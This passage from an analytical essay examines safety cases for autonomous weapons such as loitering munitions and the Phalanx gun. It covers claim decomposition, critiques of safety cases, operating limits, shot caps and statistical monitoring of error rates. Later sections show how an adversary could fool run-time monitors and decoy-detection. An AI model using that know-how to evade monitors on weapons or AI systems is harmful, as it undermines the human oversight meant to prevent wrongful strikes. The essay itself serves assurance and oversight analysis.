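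A safety case for a loitering munition might claim that it attacks civilian vehicles in fewer than one in 10,000 engagements in open desert by day. The case would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and list of assumptions. For example, the munition stays inside its assigned area, its software recognizes civilian vehicles, and the crew can call it off if one appears. If there are five smaller claims and reviewers are 98% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

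Mathematical proof can support some of the claims. Haugh and colleagues give the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Proving that it will never attack an ambulance is far harder, because someone would first have to define an ambulance precisely in terms of the sensor's data. Haugh and colleagues add that such methods work only on fairly small systems, and that any change risks invalidating the proof.

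Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why autonomous weapons need a broader safety case than older weapons do. A rifle's safety certificate covers the risk that it explodes in the user's face, but not the risk that the user shoots someone on their own side, which armies manage through screening and training. In an autonomous weapon, part of that second risk depends on the design. Tate and Sparrow want evidence that even unidentified catastrophic risks are extremely rare, in a form that persuades people outside the programme office. No assurance case can meet that standard for a tactic the enemy has kept hidden unless the design limits what any tactic could do.

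In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Tate proposes that a certifying authority license each system only for the conditions in which testing has shown it to be dependable. Testers would also examine how the system reaches its decisions. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to detect it, failed to recognize it, or lacked the information that trees are solid. It may also have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. If testers can show that the vehicle avoids trees for the right reason, they have grounds to expect it to avoid trees it has never encountered.

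This is the most promising part of the proposal because reasons, unlike a count of successes, can apply to new situations. It is also the hardest to carry out for weapons that rely on neural networks. Haugh and colleagues call the relationship between a learned system's inputs and outputs "fundamentally opaque". If engineers build a system to report its own reasons, testers must check whether the reports are true.

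Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, is the best-known critic of safety cases. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), she objects that they invite confirmation bias, because people who presume a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also objects that engineers often try to provide the assurance after the fact. According to MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the official report on the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan cited safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety".

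Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that Leveson hasn't shown that safety cases don't work, and that published data from the North Sea oil industry don't support her criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the objections but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also say that one could ask whether any safety activity is effective.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers have long countered confirmation bias with "defeaters", which are claims about how a safety argument might be wrong. For the loitering munition, a defeater might be "a cheap decoy can fool both sensors". The programme could pay an independent team to try to build such a decoy. If the team fails, the safety argument is somewhat stronger, though a real enemy may have more time and better ideas.

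Khlaaf and West criticize AI companies for using the term "safety case" without an agreed limit on risk. They say a safety case should show that a system meets a threshold the public has set beforehand through democratic institutions. Industrial safety has such thresholds, and at the strictest level they list, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. The Pentagon's directive sets no such threshold, so whoever writes an assurance case for an autonomous weapon could choose one that the evidence happens to meet.

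### Operating limits

A commander who halves the opportunities for error, without making the remaining ones more dangerous, halves the expected number of catastrophic errors even if nobody knows the error rate.

Design and operating limits both reduce the risk from the Phalanx gun that defends warships. Its rounds travel only a few kilometres, so it can't hit a distant town. The crew can reserve automatic mode for an expected attack and restrict it to fast objects approaching the ship. If they switch it on for 20 minutes during each of ten alerts in a 30-day patrol, it runs for 200 minutes out of 43,200. If friendly aircraft passed at random times, their exposure would be 216 times lower than if automatic mode were on for the whole patrol. The real reduction would be smaller, since friendly aircraft are likely to be in the air during an attack.

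The drawback of these limits is that a missile may arrive while automatic mode is off. A missile detected 15 km away and travelling at 300 metres per second hits the ship in 50 seconds, and the crew would have to notice it and switch the gun on in that time. A slow drone might also get through because it flies below the minimum speed set for targets. An enemy who learns the limits will try to attack outside them.

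A loitering munition needs stricter limits than a ship's gun because it may search a large area for hours. Its commander could restrict it to a stretch of desert, a 30-minute flight and attacks on transmitting radars. Each restriction lets some real targets escape, and the enemy may move its radars into a village just outside the permitted area. Inside the area, the limits don't help the munition distinguish a radar from a decoy transmitter beside a road.

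Narrow operating limits can also make testing feasible. If only five of 50 known enemy tactics are possible at sea, a programme that confines its weapon to the sea needs about 15,000 error-free trials instead of 150,000 to show an error rate below one in 1,000 against each tactic. This reduction is justified only if the programme has correctly identified which tactics are possible at sea.

A cap on the number of shots limits the damage even if the weapon is wrong every time, which no test result can do. If a commander releases ten single-warhead munitions and checks the results before releasing more, a fault shared by the whole fleet can cause at most ten wrong strikes before someone has a chance to notice it. The same limit applies if the enemy uses a tactic it has never shown before. However, if each check takes two hours, the force can make only 120 attacks a day, and a force that needs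 1,000 a day to stop an invasion would probably drop the cap.

Operating limits have to work even when the target-recognition software fails. Fuel is a dependable time limit because a munition can't fly without it. A timer or a mechanical stop on a turret is simple enough to test in the same way as a lock in a fuze. A boundary enforced by satellite navigation is weaker because an enemy could send false position signals and lead the weapon outside it.

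Armed forces have resisted safety features for the same reasons they might resist these limits. In the late 1950s, the US Army objected to an extra safety switch on missile warheads because it might stop the warheads from working when needed. Weaver reports that only half of US nuclear weapons had the new safety design in 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended it.

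### How long it takes to notice a change

Monitoring fielded weapons, as the Pentagon's directive requires, can limit the damage from a new enemy tactic. But monitoring that relies on counting catastrophic errors can't reveal a problem until some have happened.

Suppose a weapon's catastrophic error rate jumps from one in 1,000 engagements to one in 100. Each error is ten times as likely at the new rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of a change by ten. Each engagement without an error reduces those odds by about 0.9%. In logarithms, which let analysts add up the evidence, the average gain per engagement at the new rate is

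0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. At 0.0141 per engagement, reaching that total takes an average of at least 213 engagements, during which the force would expect about two more catastrophes.

A force could come close to this with a simple rule, such as pausing whenever two errors occur within 178 engagements of each other. After the jump, the rule would take about 220 engagements on average to stop the weapon. At the old rate, it would cause a false alarm about once every 7,100 engagements, or roughly once a week for a force that fights 1,000 a day. An enemy who knew the rule might try to cause two errors to ground the weapon.

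Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the rate only doubles, from one in 1,000 to one in 500, detection takes an average of at least 7,700 engagements, during which about 15 catastrophic errors occur.

These figures assume that observers notice every error immediately. If they notice one in ten, detecting the jump to one error in 100 engagements takes at least 2,135 engagements on average, during which the weapon makes about 21 catastrophic errors. If it then takes three days to establish that a strike hit the wrong building, a force fighting 1,000 engagements a day will fight another 3,000 in that time and, at the same error rate, make about 30 more wrong strikes.

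Monitoring detects a change sooner if it counts events more common than catastrophes. Software could record each time the radar and camera disagree about a target and the weapon holds fire. If the new tactic raised the rate of these near misses from one in 100 engagements to one in ten, gathering 20-to-1 evidence of the increase would take an average of at least 21 engagements, with about 0.2 catastrophic errors expected in that time. This works only if near misses and catastrophic errors rise together. A decoy that fools both sensors produces no disagreement, so the near-miss rate might not change.

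Haugh and colleagues also discuss run-time monitors, which check a system while it operates and could stop it before it attacks. Such a monitor might block an attack if the scene looked unlike anything in the training data. The enemy could then protect its vehicles by making them look unfamiliar, and the monitor would still allow an attack on a decoy that closely resembled a familiar launcher.

Some attacks will be over before review can begin. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machine decisions may be too fast or too remote for adequate human oversight. If 300 weapons attack within ten minutes at an error rate of one in 100, about three will hit the wrong target before a reviewer has watched the first recording. The commander can reduce that number only before launch, by sending fewer weapons or giving them tighter limits.
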